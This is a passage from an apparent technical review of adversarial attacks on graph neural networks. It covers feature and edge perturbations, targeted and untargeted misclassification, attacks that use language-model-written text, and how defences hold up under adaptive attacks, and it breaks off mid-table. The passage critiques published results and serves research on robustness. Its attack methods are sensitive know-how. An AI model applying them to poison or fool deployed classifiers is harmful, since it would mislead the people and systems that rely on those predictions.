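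The last column shows that a high average degree protects a victim only against typical neighbours. On Twitter, editing the neighbour with the fewest links reduced accuracy by 33.3 points, while editing the victim directly reduced it by only 9.0. This gap of 24.3 points is larger than the variation between runs with chosen attackers on Twitter, which was around 10 points. The GCN's coefficients may explain the gap, because they give more weight to senders with few links. Such a sender also keeps more of its own features in the first layer. Suppose a victim has 45 neighbours, one of which has no other links, while the rest are as well connected as the victim. After two layers, the poorly connected neighbour has an influence weight of 0.054 on the victim, compared with 0.032 for the victim's own features.

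Depth can reverse which neighbour makes the better attacker. With the standard GCN coefficients, $a$ and $b$ have these influence weights on $v$:

| Layers | $a$ (one link) | $b$ (two links) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Limit | 0.236 | 0.289 |

In a shallow network, the attacker should prefer the neighbour with few links. In a deep network, the weight approaches $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ divided by the total degree, so well-connected nodes have more influence. A rule for choosing attacker nodes that works on a two-layer GCN may therefore fail on a deeper one.

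### Deeper networks, rewired graphs and unlike neighbours

To test longer distances, Finkelshtein and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on the three citation graphs and placed the attacker one to eight steps away. The attack weakened with distance up to about four steps, after which moving the attacker further away made little difference. They suggest that the network needs only a few layers and learns to pass on little through the others. Over-squashing could produce the same curve, because an attacker four steps away may already have almost no influence. The test varied distance at a fixed depth, so it doesn't show whether an eight-layer network is safer than a two-layer one against the same attacker.

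Xu and colleagues designed jumping knowledge networks to avoid the drawbacks of a fixed depth by letting each node draw on the results of several layers. A victim in a dense region could then rely on early layers, before its neighbourhood becomes too large. But the attack on all nodes by Mafi and colleagues still damaged jumping knowledge networks, among others, about as much as a GCN.

Rewiring, which adds or removes edges before message passing, could help an attacker by shortening paths. If the four-node graph gained an edge between $a$ and $b$, the influence of $a$ on $b$ after two layers of averaging would rise from 0.083 to 0.208. The effect is less predictable on real graphs. Saber and Salehi-Abari didn't test attacks, but they found that rewiring often increased over-squashing in node-classification graphs, and that changes in accuracy were unrelated to over-squashing. Graph diffusion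 is also a form of rewiring, and in the certificates for Soft Medoid, adding it to a GCN barely changed the score for feature perturbations.

Dilution helps an attacked node only if its neighbours' clean messages support the right class. In a heterophilous graph, most edges join nodes of different classes, so averaging may shrink the classification margin even without an attack. Mafi and colleagues tested three such graphs, Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, which are built from university web pages. On Wisconsin, a two-layer GCN misclassified 47.1 percent of nodes without an attack, 65.9 percent under a 40-step gradient attack, and 73.7 percent under their own attack. They link the results to a largest eigenvalue of about 2.2 to 2.3 for the normalised graph matrix, but this contradicts their own proof that the value is exactly 1 for any undirected graph.

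With the same total budget spread over many more nodes, the attack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 82.7 to 16.0 percent. This was a larger loss than on Wisconsin, so the results don't show that heterophilous graphs are more fragile. The training splits and features differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of unlike neighbours. It does show that having mostly similar neighbours doesn't protect a node when the attacker can edit all of them.

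## Does the victim reach the attacker's class or only leave its own?

The accuracy figures for these attacks don't show which wrong class the model predicted, but some attackers need a particular one. If a bank's model sorts accounts only into fraudulent and legitimate, an account that leaves one class always enters the other. Cora has seven classes, so an attacker who wants the model to label a neural-networks paper as theory gains nothing if the model labels it as probabilistic methods instead.

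### One inequality or several

Suppose that every edited node receives the same edit, as in the threshold formula for influence weights, and let $I$ be the total influence weight of the edited nodes on the victim. Write $s_c$ for the victim's clean score for class $c$, and $g_c$ for the amount by which the edit would change that score at an influence weight of 1. After the attack, class $c$ scores $s_c + I g_c$. If $y$ is the true class, an untargeted attack succeeds when

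$$s_c + I g_c > s_y + I g_y \quad \text{for at least one class } c \neq y .$$

A targeted attack on class $t$ succeeds only when

$$s_t + I g_t > s_c + I g_c \quad \text{for every class } c \neq t .$$

On Cora, six inequalities have to hold together, and each of them is one boundary of the target region.

With a third class added, the four-node graph shows how $v$ can leave its true class without reaching the target class. Let $v$'s clean scores be 1.0 for the true class, 0.4 for the target class and 0.7 for the third class, and let an edit change them by −1, +1 and +0.2 per unit of influence. The third class overtakes the true class at an influence of 0.25, and the target class overtakes the true class at 0.3. But the target class doesn't overtake the third class until 0.375. The network therefore puts $v$ in the third class when the influence is between 0.25 and 0.375.

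| Edited nodes | Influence on $v$ | True class | Target class | Third class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.188 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.74 | true |
| $b$ | 0.229 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.75 | true |
| $v$ | 0.354 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.77 | third |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.417 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.78 | target |

Editing $v$ itself would have been enough if the true and target classes had been the only ones. Because there is a third class, the same edit still causes a misclassification, but not into the target class.

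A different edit can fix this without any more influence. Suppose another choice of words changes the scores by −0.8, +1 and −0.2. This edit moves the target class past the true class more slowly than the first edit does, but it lowers the third class's score. The target class now takes the lead at 0.333, so editing $v$ alone succeeds. The best edit for a targeted attack may therefore differ from the one that most favours the target class over the true class.

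Too much influence can also spoil a targeted attack. Suppose the original example had a fourth class with a clean score of 0.1 that rises by 1.5 per unit of influence. $v$ would still enter the target region at an influence of 0.375, but it would leave at 0.6, where the fourth class overtakes the target. Editing $v$, $b$ and $c$ together, with an influence of 0.81, would therefore move $v$ into the fourth class.

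### Targeted success with one attacker node

The single-node study by Finkelshtein and colleagues includes a targeted version of its attack. The attacker reduces the cross-entropy loss for the chosen class instead of increasing the loss for the victim's predicted class. The gradient of this loss raises the chosen class's score and lowers each rival's score in proportion to the rival's current probability, so the attack accounts for every class that the chosen one must outscore. It stops when the network predicts the chosen class or the budget runs out.

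The table gives the percentage of test nodes that a two-layer GCN assigned to the chosen class after the attack. The attacker edits the features of one node in the first four rows and adds or removes one edge in the last two.

| Change | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random node within two steps | 9.1 | 21.6 | 12.7 |
| Random node, not a neighbour | 4.2 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Node chosen by gradient | 14.5 | 27.9 | 15.9 |
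| Neighbour with fewest links | 17.0 | 30.9 | 17.2 |
| One edge at a random node | 8.0 | 14.8 | 20.1 |
| One edge chosen from the whole graph | 59.4 | 78.7 | 80.1 |

Even the low figures in the first rows may overstate the attack's success. Finkelshtein and colleagues measure success as the share of test nodes that the attack forces to a specific label, but they don't state how they chose the labels or whether they excluded nodes that the network already assigned to them. The clean GCN misclassified 19.5 percent of test nodes on Cora, 31.5 percent on CiteSeer and 21.5 percent on PubMed. If they chose the target labels evenly from the wrong classes and excluded no nodes, about 3, 6 and 11 percent of nodes would have counted as successes before any attack. On PubMed, which has only two wrong classes, that would account for nearly all of the 12.4 percent success rate for attacks from non-neighbours.

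Subtracting these estimates leaves about 6, 15 and 2 points for a random attacker. The untargeted attack lowered accuracy by 9.0, 20.8 and 4.2 points, so by this estimate the targeted attack succeeded between half and three quarters as often. The comparison is rough because targeted successes can also include nodes that were already misclassified and moved to another wrong class.

In experiments by Finkelshtein and colleagues, editing one node sometimes moved a victim into the attacker's chosen class, and editing a well-placed neighbour did so more often. These results contradict the claim in their abstract and conclusion that slight changes to one arbitrary node are enough to move any victim into a class of the attacker's choice. With a random attacker node on Cora, the attack failed for more than nine in ten victims. The highest success rate for any feature attack was 64.8 percent, against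 a GIN on CiteSeer that classified only 39.5 percent of nodes correctly without an attack.

Other studies report much higher success, but only at moving the victim out of its own class. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) added one new node with one edge and optimised both the edge and the node's features for each victim. A GCN then misclassified 100 percent of nodes on a Reddit graph, 98.6 percent on a graph of products and 95.0 percent on CiteSeer. Tao and colleagues call the attack targeted because it aims at chosen nodes, but their objective counts any wrong class. GRIMM's claim that poisoned nodes converge to the attacker's class has a similar problem, because its motivating experiment uses Metattack, which is designed to lower overall accuracy and has no target class.

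### Why one edge can do more than many words

The last row of the table stands out. One well-chosen edge sent most victims to the chosen class, while up to 14 word changes at a well-placed neighbour did so for only 17 percent of victims on Cora. In a linear network, the two kinds of change enter the scores differently. A feature edit $\delta_u$ at node $u$ changes $v$'s scores by $[\hat M^2]_{vu}\,\delta_u W$, where $\hat M$ holds the GCN's coefficients and $W$ combines the two weight matrices. The influence weight stays fixed and only the content changes. An edge change replaces $\hat M$ by a new matrix $\hat M'$, and the scores change by

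$$\sum_i \big([\hat M'^2]_{vi} - [\hat M^2]_{vi}\big)\, x_i W .$$

This sum includes the complete feature vector of every node near the victim. Adding an edge brings all the words of another paper into the sum, and removing one takes out a paper that supported the right class.

In the earlier example with two words and two classes, adding the second word to $a$ reduced $v$'s lead of 0.083 by 0.188. Removing the edge between $a$ and $v$ instead leaves $v$ in a triangle with $b$ and $c$, which both contain the second word. Each of the three nodes then has a weight of one third, so $v$'s scores become 0.33 and 0.67. This reduces the lead by 0.417, which is more than adding the second word to $a$ and deleting its first word would together.

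The result for edges depends heavily on the network. The best-edge attack reached the chosen class in 45 to 65 percent of cases against a GIN, but in only 6 to 22 percent against a GAT and 9 to 20 percent against GraphSAGE. The low rates may reflect poor choices of edge rather than resistance to edge changes. Finkelshtein and colleagues select the edge by its gradient, which can misjudge the effect of adding or removing a whole edge, just as it can for a word flip. This may have happened with GATs, where choosing from the whole graph was hardly better than using a random attacker's edges.

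### How Nettack chooses between words and edges

Nettack avoids this problem by computing the effect of whole changes. Zügner and colleagues first train the GCN without a ReLU that serves as a stand-in for the network under attack. Because nothing separates its two weight matrices, they learn them as the single matrix $W$. With $X$ for the matrix of all feature vectors, Nettack tries to maximise

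$$\max_{c \neq y}\, [\hat M^2 X W]_{vc} - [\hat M^2 X W]_{vy} .$$

This is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the true class $y$. Once it is positive, the stand-in misclassifies the victim.

For a given wrong class $c$, adding word $i$ to node $u$ changes the lead by

$$[\hat M^2]_{vu}\,\big(W_{ic} - W_{iy}\big),$$

and removing the word has the opposite effect. The first factor is the influence weight and the second is the push of that word, so Nettack's feature attack applies the influence-weight account to one word at a time. For edges, it recalculates the victim's row of $\hat M^2$ after each possible addition or removal. Zügner and colleagues derive an update that takes constant time per entry, which makes this affordable.

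At each step, Nettack finds the best permitted word change and the best permitted edge change, and keeps whichever increases the lead more. It repeats this on the altered graph until it has used up the budget. It rejects words that would look odd in a paper and edges that would noticeably change the distribution of links per node. Zügner and colleagues then train the real network on the altered graph or, in the evasion version, run the already trained network on it.

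On the stand-in network for Cora, changing only edges increased the lead more than changing only words. Combining them worked best and needed about three changes on average to cause an error. On a graph of political blogs, a GCN still classified 41 percent of the victims correctly after an attack that used gradients, compared with 6 percent after Nettack, which scores changes exactly. Zügner and colleagues found that the gradient for an edge often differed from the actual effect of flipping it, sometimes in sign.

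Because Nettack is untargeted, in the three-class example it would first look for words that favour the third class, which starts closest to the true one. Replacing $c$ with a fixed target $t$ would not be enough, since the attack could then raise $t$ above the true class but leave $t$ below the third. A targeted version has to increase the target's smallest lead over any other class.

### Linking victims to nodes of the target class

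An attacker who can add edges can use the same few nodes against many victims. Dai, Zhu and Luo (2020), in *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*, start with a few attack nodes that already belong to the target class. They attach two fake nodes with no features to each, then add words to the fake nodes as features. When the attacker later links a victim to the attack nodes, the fake nodes are two steps from the victim, so in a two-layer GCN their words reach it through the attack nodes.

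To choose the words, Dai and colleagues pick 20 sample nodes from other classes and treat each as if it were linked to the fake nodes. For each sample node, they take the difference between the target class's probability and that of the class the network currently predicts, and compute its gradient. They add up these gradients, set the fake-node word with the largest total to 1, and repeat this up to 25 times. The network's weights stay fixed, and the attack uses the same fake nodes for every victim. Because the objective compares the target with whichever class currently leads, it accounts for cases where a third class, rather than the target, takes the lead.

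The average success rate across Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed was 83 percent with three attack nodes and six fake nodes, and 53 percent with one attack node and two fake nodes. With three attack nodes, the rate varied by target class, from 54.6 percent for one class on Cora to 99.6 percent for one on CiteSeer. Recomputing the words from new random samples of 20 nodes changed the rates by only a few points, so the samples can't explain this range. Some target regions seem much easier to reach than others.

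Dai and colleagues aim to move test nodes into a target class, but they define a successful attack more loosely, as one that makes the GCN misclassify a test node. They appear to have counted only nodes that reached the target class. With a single attack node, the success rate was as low as 12.5 percent on Cora and 17.1 percent on CiteSeer. Counting all errors should have given higher rates, because the GCNs in the single-node study misclassified 19.5 percent of nodes on Cora and 31.5 percent on CiteSeer without any attack.

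These rates are far higher than those for editing features at one existing node. The new edges probably explain much of the difference, because each victim gains up to four neighbours that genuinely belong to the target class. Dai and colleagues didn't test the attack with the fake nodes left empty, so it isn't clear how much the optimised words add.

### Which directions can text produce?

In the calculations so far, the attacker can choose any edit within the budget. When features come from text, the attacker has to find words that produce the edit, which is easy if each feature records one word, as in Cora, but harder if the features are averages of word vectors. Finkelshtein and colleagues point out that changing a few entries of such an average may fool the network even though no text would produce the result. For their Twitter graph, they counted the 10,000 most frequent words in the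 original posts and computed the features as $x = Ef$, where $f$ holds the word frequencies and $E$ the word vectors. The attack then changes $f$, so every edit has the form $E\,\delta f$ and corresponds to using some words more and others less.

A language model that reads the whole text has no such simple formula. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this restricts an attacker who adds new papers to a citation graph. They used GTR, a language model that turns each text into a vector of length 1. In one test, the attacker directly inserted the vectors that did the most damage. In another, they used a program that reconstructs text from vectors to write papers matching those vectors as closely as possible, then ran the papers through GTR again. They also asked GPT-3.5 to write misleading papers directly. The table gives the accuracy of a three-layer GCN,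 in percent, under the most damaging version of each attack.

| New papers | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Any vectors | 31.1 | 38.3 |
| Vectors turned into text | 71.4 | 59.0 |
| The same, with vectors kept similar to real papers | 65.8 | 58.6 |
| Text written by GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 75.4 |

On Cora, turning the vectors into text removed more than two thirds of the damage. The text's vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended ones (1 means the same direction, 0 no relation). Keeping the vectors similar to those of real papers raised this to 0.67, but the text was still incoherent. GPT-3.5 wrote readable papers that did little harm. One prompt asked it for papers that could belong to several classes, which might push a victim out of its own class but would be a poor way to move it into a chosen one.

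Lei and colleagues had more success with word features. They used gradients to select the most harmful words, then asked a language model to write a text that contained them, blocking it from using words that had to stay absent. On Cora, this reduced accuracy from 86.5 to about 48 percent. But when they encoded the same texts with GTR, accuracy fell only from 87.2 to about 78 percent. A text that pushes victims in a harmful direction under one encoder may push them in a fairly harmless direction under another, and the attacker often won't know which encoder the defender uses.

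Length and similarity impose further limits. Suppose a victim's paper contains $k$ vocabulary words and a fake neighbour may contain $m$, and a defender cuts the edge between them unless their cosine similarity exceeds $c$. If the fake paper shares $p$ words with the victim, its similarity is $p/\sqrt{mk}$. It therefore needs more than $c\sqrt{mk}$ shared words, which leaves room for at most

$$m - c\sqrt{mk}$$

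words from other classes. For a victim with 19 words, about the Cora average, and a required similarity of 0.5, a fake paper of 19 words can contain 9 harmful ones, and one of 10 words can contain 3. Longer lists help the attacker in theory. In practice, the language models left out more and more of the required words as the lists grew, and on Cora and CiteSeer the attack worked best when a text used about 10 percent of the 500-word vocabulary.

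*Navigating the Black Box* (2025) likewise attributes the weakness of text attacks to the smaller set of vectors that text can produce. On one of the paper's graphs, however, its text attack did much better than two older attacks that insert vectors directly.

These limits matter more for a targeted attack because a single text has to satisfy all the inequalities. In the three-class example, the target class's score starts 0.3 below the third class's. If every plausible word raises the third class's score at least as much as the target's, the victim can't reach the target class at any influence weight, although it may still leave its own class.

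An attacker can find a direction that real text produces by copying text from the target class. *GRAPHTEXTACK* does something similar by giving each new node features sampled from existing nodes of one class. An evolutionary search chooses that class and the node's edges. On Cora, adding 5 percent more nodes this way reduced accuracy from 81.0 to 62.0 percent for a network with language-model features. Rewording the texts of existing papers without changing any edges reduced it only to 74.4 percent, even though the attacker could alter every text.

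The search in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, however, rewards any change in the network's confidence at nearby nodes, including an increase in confidence in the right class, so it doesn't aim for the sampled class. The final measure is overall accuracy. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, a "targeted" attack means one on chosen nodes, so its tests don't settle whether victims reach a chosen class either. They do show that edge changes remain a threat when the features come from a language model. After Nettack changed five edges per victim on Cora, a GCN classified 58.2 percent of the victims correctly with word features and 67.6 percent with the best language-model features. None of these studies tested how often an attacker can use realistic text to move a victim into a chosen class.

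## Do models designed to limit drift withstand attack?

Each of the four accounts of drift suggests a way to protect a victim node. A defender can cut or weaken suspicious edges, which lowers the influence weights of the nodes behind them. The defender can also constrain the weight matrices, replace the aggregation rule or stabilise the path of hidden states. If an account is right about what governs drift, the defence based on it should still help when the attacker knows about that defence. A defence that fails once the attacker adapts has only blocked one type of perturbation.

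### Attacks that take the defence into account

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defended network, including its weights and every defensive step, and designs the perturbation for it. Many evaluations use a weaker test called a transferred attack, in which researchers compute a perturbation on an undefended GCN and apply it to the defended network. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack may exist, and the limit from a transferred attack can be far too high.

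Suppose $v$ combines four messages with Soft Medoid at a temperature of 1, and all four equal 1 before the attack. An attacker who plans for a mean pushes $a$'s message as far as the budget allows. Raising it by 8 would move a mean by 2 but moves the Soft Medoid result by less than a millionth, so the defence looks perfect. The most damaging edit against Soft Medoid is a moderate one of 0.55, which moves its result by 0.055 and would move a mean by 0.14. The defence still helps, but less than it appeared to against the transferred attack.

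A defence can also look strong because it hides the gradient. GNNGuard, for example, ignores a neighbour if the cosine similarity between the two nodes' vectors is below 0.1. The gradient for an ignored edge may then be zero, which gives a gradient attack no information about whether the edge could matter. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) recommends replacing or removing steps that hide the gradient while computing the attack, then testing the resulting perturbation on the intact defence.

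According to *GPromptShield* (2026), most defences are vulnerable to adaptive attacks because they rely on a property that separates an attacker's edges from genuine ones. An attacker who knows the property can choose only edges that look genuine by it. The paper still describes adaptive attacks as a proposed new standard, three years after Mujkanovic and colleagues argued for them.

### Seven defences under adaptive edge attacks

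Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. They retuned these defences and the undefended GCN to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on clean data. Their attacks changed only edges, either to cause errors across the whole test set or to change the prediction for one node at a time.

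SVD-GCN filters out most of the edges that Nettack adds, but it is vulnerable to an attack adapted to it. The defence replaces the matrix of edges with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest patterns. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how well each possible edge would survive this filter and concentrated on those likely to survive. Links to well-connected nodes worked especially well. Changing 2 percent of the edges in Cora ML reduced the defended network's accuracy to below 24 percent. Developing a first working attack took about three days for SVD-GCN and half an hour for a defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes.

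The comparison of defences across budgets used the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on the whole test set, only the area above the accuracy of an ordinary neural network that ignores the graph counted. Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40 percent on average compared with transferred attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. Soft Median and GRAND kept some of their advantage in certain settings. This GRAND, which trains on copies of the data with randomly deleted features, is different from the heat-diffusion network of the same name.

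Hou and colleagues later ran adaptive edge attacks on single victims in Citeseer and got similar results. The table gives the percentage of victims classified correctly. The budgets appear to be relative to the victim's number of links.

| Network | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.3 | 44.7 | 27.3 | 6.7 |
| RGCN | 80.0 | 46.7 | 32.7 | 10.0 |
| ProGNN | 80.0 | 42.7 | 26.0 | 10.0 |
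| GNNGuard | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32.7 | 18.0 |
| GRAND | 77.3 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 16.7 |
| No graph | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

RGCN represents hidden vectors as Gaussian distributions, and ProGNN learns a cleaned-up graph during training. Results varied by several points between runs, so only GRAND is clearly ahead of the GCN at the two smaller budgets. Ignoring the graph would have been a better defence than any of these models, even at the smallest budget.

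None of this directly tests defences against feature perturbations. Six of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues chose don't address such attacks. The seventh, SVD-GCN, also simplifies the feature matrix, but in preliminary tests it was not much more robust than a GCN, even when the feature attack was not adaptive. A network that ignores the graph would also be a poor baseline for feature attacks, since it depends entirely on features. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest comparing with label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges and doesn't use features.

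### One edited node against defended networks

The single-node study by Finkelshtein and colleagues does test feature attacks. They attacked several defended networks with the same gradient method and budget they used on the ordinary GCN. One was a GCN with Soft Medoid aggregation. Another used a training method from Zügner and Günnemann (2019), which rewards margins that hold under the worst feature changes within a budget. A third, LAT-GCN, perturbs the hidden representations during training. The table gives accuracy on Cora in percent.

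| Attacker node | GCN | Robustly trained GCN | Soft Medoid | LAT-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 79.7 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Random, within two steps | 71.5 | 74.4 | 48.8 | 62.2 |
| Random, not a neighbour | 76.5 | 79.4 | 52.4 | 67.0 |
| Neighbour with fewest links | 61.2 | 66.5 | 38.7 | 52.9 |
| The victim itself | 53.4 | 54.2 | 32.4 | 44.8 |

Soft Medoid lost 30.0 points to a random attacker, more than three times as much as the GCN. It also lost more than the GCN on CiteSeer (46.1 points against 20.8) and PubMed (12.5 against 4.2). LAT-GCN did worse than the GCN on all three graphs, although Finkelshtein and colleagues used their own implementation of it.

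They conclude that robust networks are as vulnerable as a standard GCN, but this understates how well the robustly trained one did. On Cora, it was more accurate than the GCN under every attack in the table and lost only 0.3 points to attackers two steps away, though its advantage nearly disappeared when the attacker edited the victim itself. On CiteSeer, a random attacker lowered its accuracy by 13.5 points, compared with 20.8 for the GCN. But its clean accuracy was only 58.0 percent, so it was still less accurate than the GCN after the attack, at 44.5 against 47.7 percent.

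### Why might Soft Medoid do worse than an average?

The attack is consistent with Soft Medoid's high breakdown point, because even a limited drift can exceed the margin. That explains why Soft Medoid might fail to help, but not why it did so much worse than a GCN. Finkelshtein and colleagues give no reason, and the two explanations below are untested.

The first is that Soft Medoid gives central messages more weight than an average does, so an attacker whose message is central gains influence. Suppose three clean messages form an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, and the attacker's message lies at the centre. At a temperature of 1, the attacker's message receives 59 percent of the weight, compared with 25 percent under a mean. The attacker now moves it at right angles to the triangle:

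| Size of the edit | Drift with a mean | Drift with Soft Medoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.002 |

Soft Medoid almost eliminates the effect of the large edit but doubles that of the small one. If the same thing happened on Cora, the attack would have succeeded because the edited messages still looked typical of their neighbourhoods. This explanation also fits the certificates from Geisler and colleagues, in which lowering the temperature concentrated the weight further and reduced robustness to feature changes.

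The second explanation is graph diffusion, which Geisler and colleagues combined with Soft Medoid. If the attacked network used diffusion, the extra links would let an attacker two steps away send messages directly to the victim. This would explain why Soft Medoid lost 26.4 points to non-neighbours, almost as much as to random attackers in general. But diffusion barely changed a GCN's certified robustness to feature changes, so it is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Repeating the attack at several temperatures, with and without diffusion, would help separate the two explanations.

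The results still suggest that the aggregation rule matters, since networks with different rules lost very different amounts. But they also suggest that the breakdown point is a poor predictor of which rule will resist small feature edits.

### Training on attacked features

Adversarial training doesn't depend on any one account of drift. It trains the network on perturbed features, with the perturbations chosen to do the most damage:

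$$\min_\theta \sum_j \max_{\delta \in B} \ell\big(f_\theta(X + \delta)_j,\, y_j\big) .$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $B$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and $\ell$ is the loss at training node $j$. An attack first searches for the perturbation that most raises the loss under the current weights. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation, and the two steps repeat.

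The linear network shows what this does to drift. If an attacker can change node $i$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$, the worst edit reduces the margin of $j$ over class $k$ to

$$m_j - \epsilon\, [M^L]_{ji}\, \|w_k - w_y\| .$$

In the earlier threshold example, editing $a$ lowered $v$'s margin from 0.6 to 0.225, so the loss uses 0.225 as $v$'s margin. Training can raise this value by enlarging the clean margin or by making the scores less sensitive to the edit. Either change makes the drift smaller relative to the clean margin.

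Finkelshtein and colleagues trained a GCN on PubMed with their own single-node attack, giving equal weight to the clean and attacked losses. Its accuracy under attack from a random node was 73.5 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for an ordinarily trained GCN, and its clean accuracy fell from 78.5 to 76.0 percent. Training against attacks from the neighbour with the fewest links didn't help against that attack either. Finkelshtein and colleagues suggest that the network's robustness didn't extend to new nodes because it had only 60 labelled nodes to learn from. This is plausible, since Wen and colleagues found the same kind of gap between training and test nodes, but Finkelshtein and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with more labels.

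*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) reports more favourable results on a Reddit graph. Under an attack that injects new nodes, adversarial training raised accuracy from 86.0 to 90.2 percent for GraphSAGE and from 91.8 to 93.1 percent for another network, TAGCN. But TAGCN reached 95.9 percent with layer normalisation, which simply rescales the hidden vectors. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that the benchmark uses only transferred attacks, so adaptive attacks might reduce these gains.

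Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, bring perturbations of features, edges, weights and hidden representations into one scheme. They note that changing any of the first three also changes the hidden representations. For features, the first layer before its nonlinearity gives

$$M(X + \Delta_X)W = MXW + M\Delta_X W ,$$

so the feature change has the same effect as adding $M\Delta_X W$ to the hidden representations. Their method, PerturbEmbedding, therefore perturbs the hidden representations directly. Instead of running a gradient attack in each round, it trains a second network to generate damaging perturbations.

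The equivalence holds in only one direction, because a feature attack cannot produce every change to the hidden representations. In the four-node graph, after one layer of averaging, an edit to $a$ can change only the representations of $a$ and $v$, and the drift at $a$ is always twice the drift at $v$. A free perturbation of the hidden representations can change all four nodes independently. Training against such perturbations may therefore protect the network from many changes that feature attacks cannot produce, at the expense of protection from those they can.

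Most of the reported gains are in accuracy on unattacked graphs. Adversarial PerturbEmbedding raised a GCN's accuracy from 87.3 to 87.8 percent on Cora and from 50.7 to 56.5 percent on Squirrel, a graph where most linked nodes belong to different classes. Random perturbations of the hidden representations did about as well as adversarial ones, beating them in 11 of 21 combinations of network and graph. This suggests that the benefit comes largely from varied training data rather than from training against worst-case perturbations.

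The robustness tests in that study changed only edges, so they don't contradict the negative result on PubMed. The networks were also trained with labels for 60 percent of the nodes, or about 11,800 on PubMed, compared with 60 nodes in the single-node study. A feature attack on networks trained with different numbers of labels would show whether the lack of labels caused the negative result.

Adversarial training is also less suited to poisoning than to evasion because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues note, it needs clean data to perturb. If the attacker has already changed the training data, adversarial training may train the network to keep its predictions stable around the poisoned data.

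### Adding noise to hidden representations

Random perturbations can also serve as a defence in their own right. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024), add Gaussian noise to the hidden representations during both training and prediction. The same input can then give different outputs, so they measure the effect of an attack by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and perturbed output distributions. For feature attacks on a two-layer GCN with noise of variance $\beta$, they limit this divergence to

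$$\gamma = \frac{\big(\|W^{(2)}\|\,\|W^{(1)}\|\,\epsilon\big)^2}{2\beta} .$$

The numerator is the square of the usual drift limit from the weight matrices. The rest follows because two Gaussian distributions with the same variance $\beta$ and means a distance $d$ apart have a divergence of $d^2/(2\beta)$. More noise makes the two distributions harder to tell apart but doesn't reduce the average drift.

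A lower divergence therefore needn't mean a safer prediction. In the same threshold example, editing both $a$ and $b$ lowered $v$'s margin to −0.233. Suppose the noise adds a Gaussian error to this margin:

| Variance of the noise | Divergence | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8.7 | 99.9% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 73% | 41% |

The divergence falls 25-fold, but the most likely class still changes from right to wrong, and the extra noise causes more errors when there is no attack. If noise helps in practice, it is probably because training with it leads to weights that give larger margins relative to the drift, an effect the theorem doesn't cover.

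The feature attacks in this study used OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph of computer science papers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | No attack | Random noise, scale 1 | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-k | 56.0 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| AirGNN | 61.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 |
| RGCN | 65.1 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| NoisyGCN | 66.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 |

NoisyGCN, the version based on a GCN, had the highest accuracy throughout, but it also had the highest accuracy before any attack. It lost 2.0 points under the gradient attack, and RGCN lost 1.5. AirGNN and GCN-k, which adds a measure of feature similarity to message passing, each lost about 6 points. The table has no plain GCN, so it doesn't show how much the noise contributed. That comparison matters because in the GCORN experiments, a gradient attack on the same graph did little damage even to an undefended GCN.

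The gradient attack also did less damage than the random noise in all four networks. This gives some reason to doubt that the attack was close to the worst case, although the two perturbations may have had different sizes. A gradient from a single run may point in a poor direction when the defence is randomised, so a strong attacker averages gradients over many runs. Ennadir and colleagues don't say whether their attack did this. RGCN, which also relies on randomness, was barely better than a GCN under the adaptive edge attacks on Citeseer.

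### Orthonormal weights and stable dynamics

Abbahaddou and colleagues call GCORN attack-independent because the theory behind its orthonormal weights doesn't assume a particular attack, but their accuracy figures still depend on the attacks they used. No independent adaptive feature attack on GCORN appears to exist, although one should be fairly simple to build, because the weights are fixed after training and an attacker can compute gradients through them as in any GCN. Near-orthonormal matrices also tend to preserve the length of gradients, so they are less likely than a hard filter to hide gradients from an attacker.

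A stronger search might still find more damaging perturbations. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the usual cross-entropy loss is poorly suited to attacks, because a higher loss doesn't always mean a more successful attack. To attack a single node, they instead maximised the margin by which the highest wrong-class score exceeded the true-class score. A demanding test of GCORN would use that objective from many starting points, with the attacker limited to perturbing a few nodes.

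There is more evidence on stable dynamics, because Zhao and colleagues ran some of their node-injection attacks with full access to their Hamiltonian networks. The next table gives accuracy in percent under TDGIA, an attack that looks for weak points in the graph and connects the new nodes there. GRAND is the heat-diffusion network.

| Network | Graph | No attack | Computed on a substitute | Computed on the network itself |
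|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | Citeseer | 74.1 | 72.1 | 63.3 |
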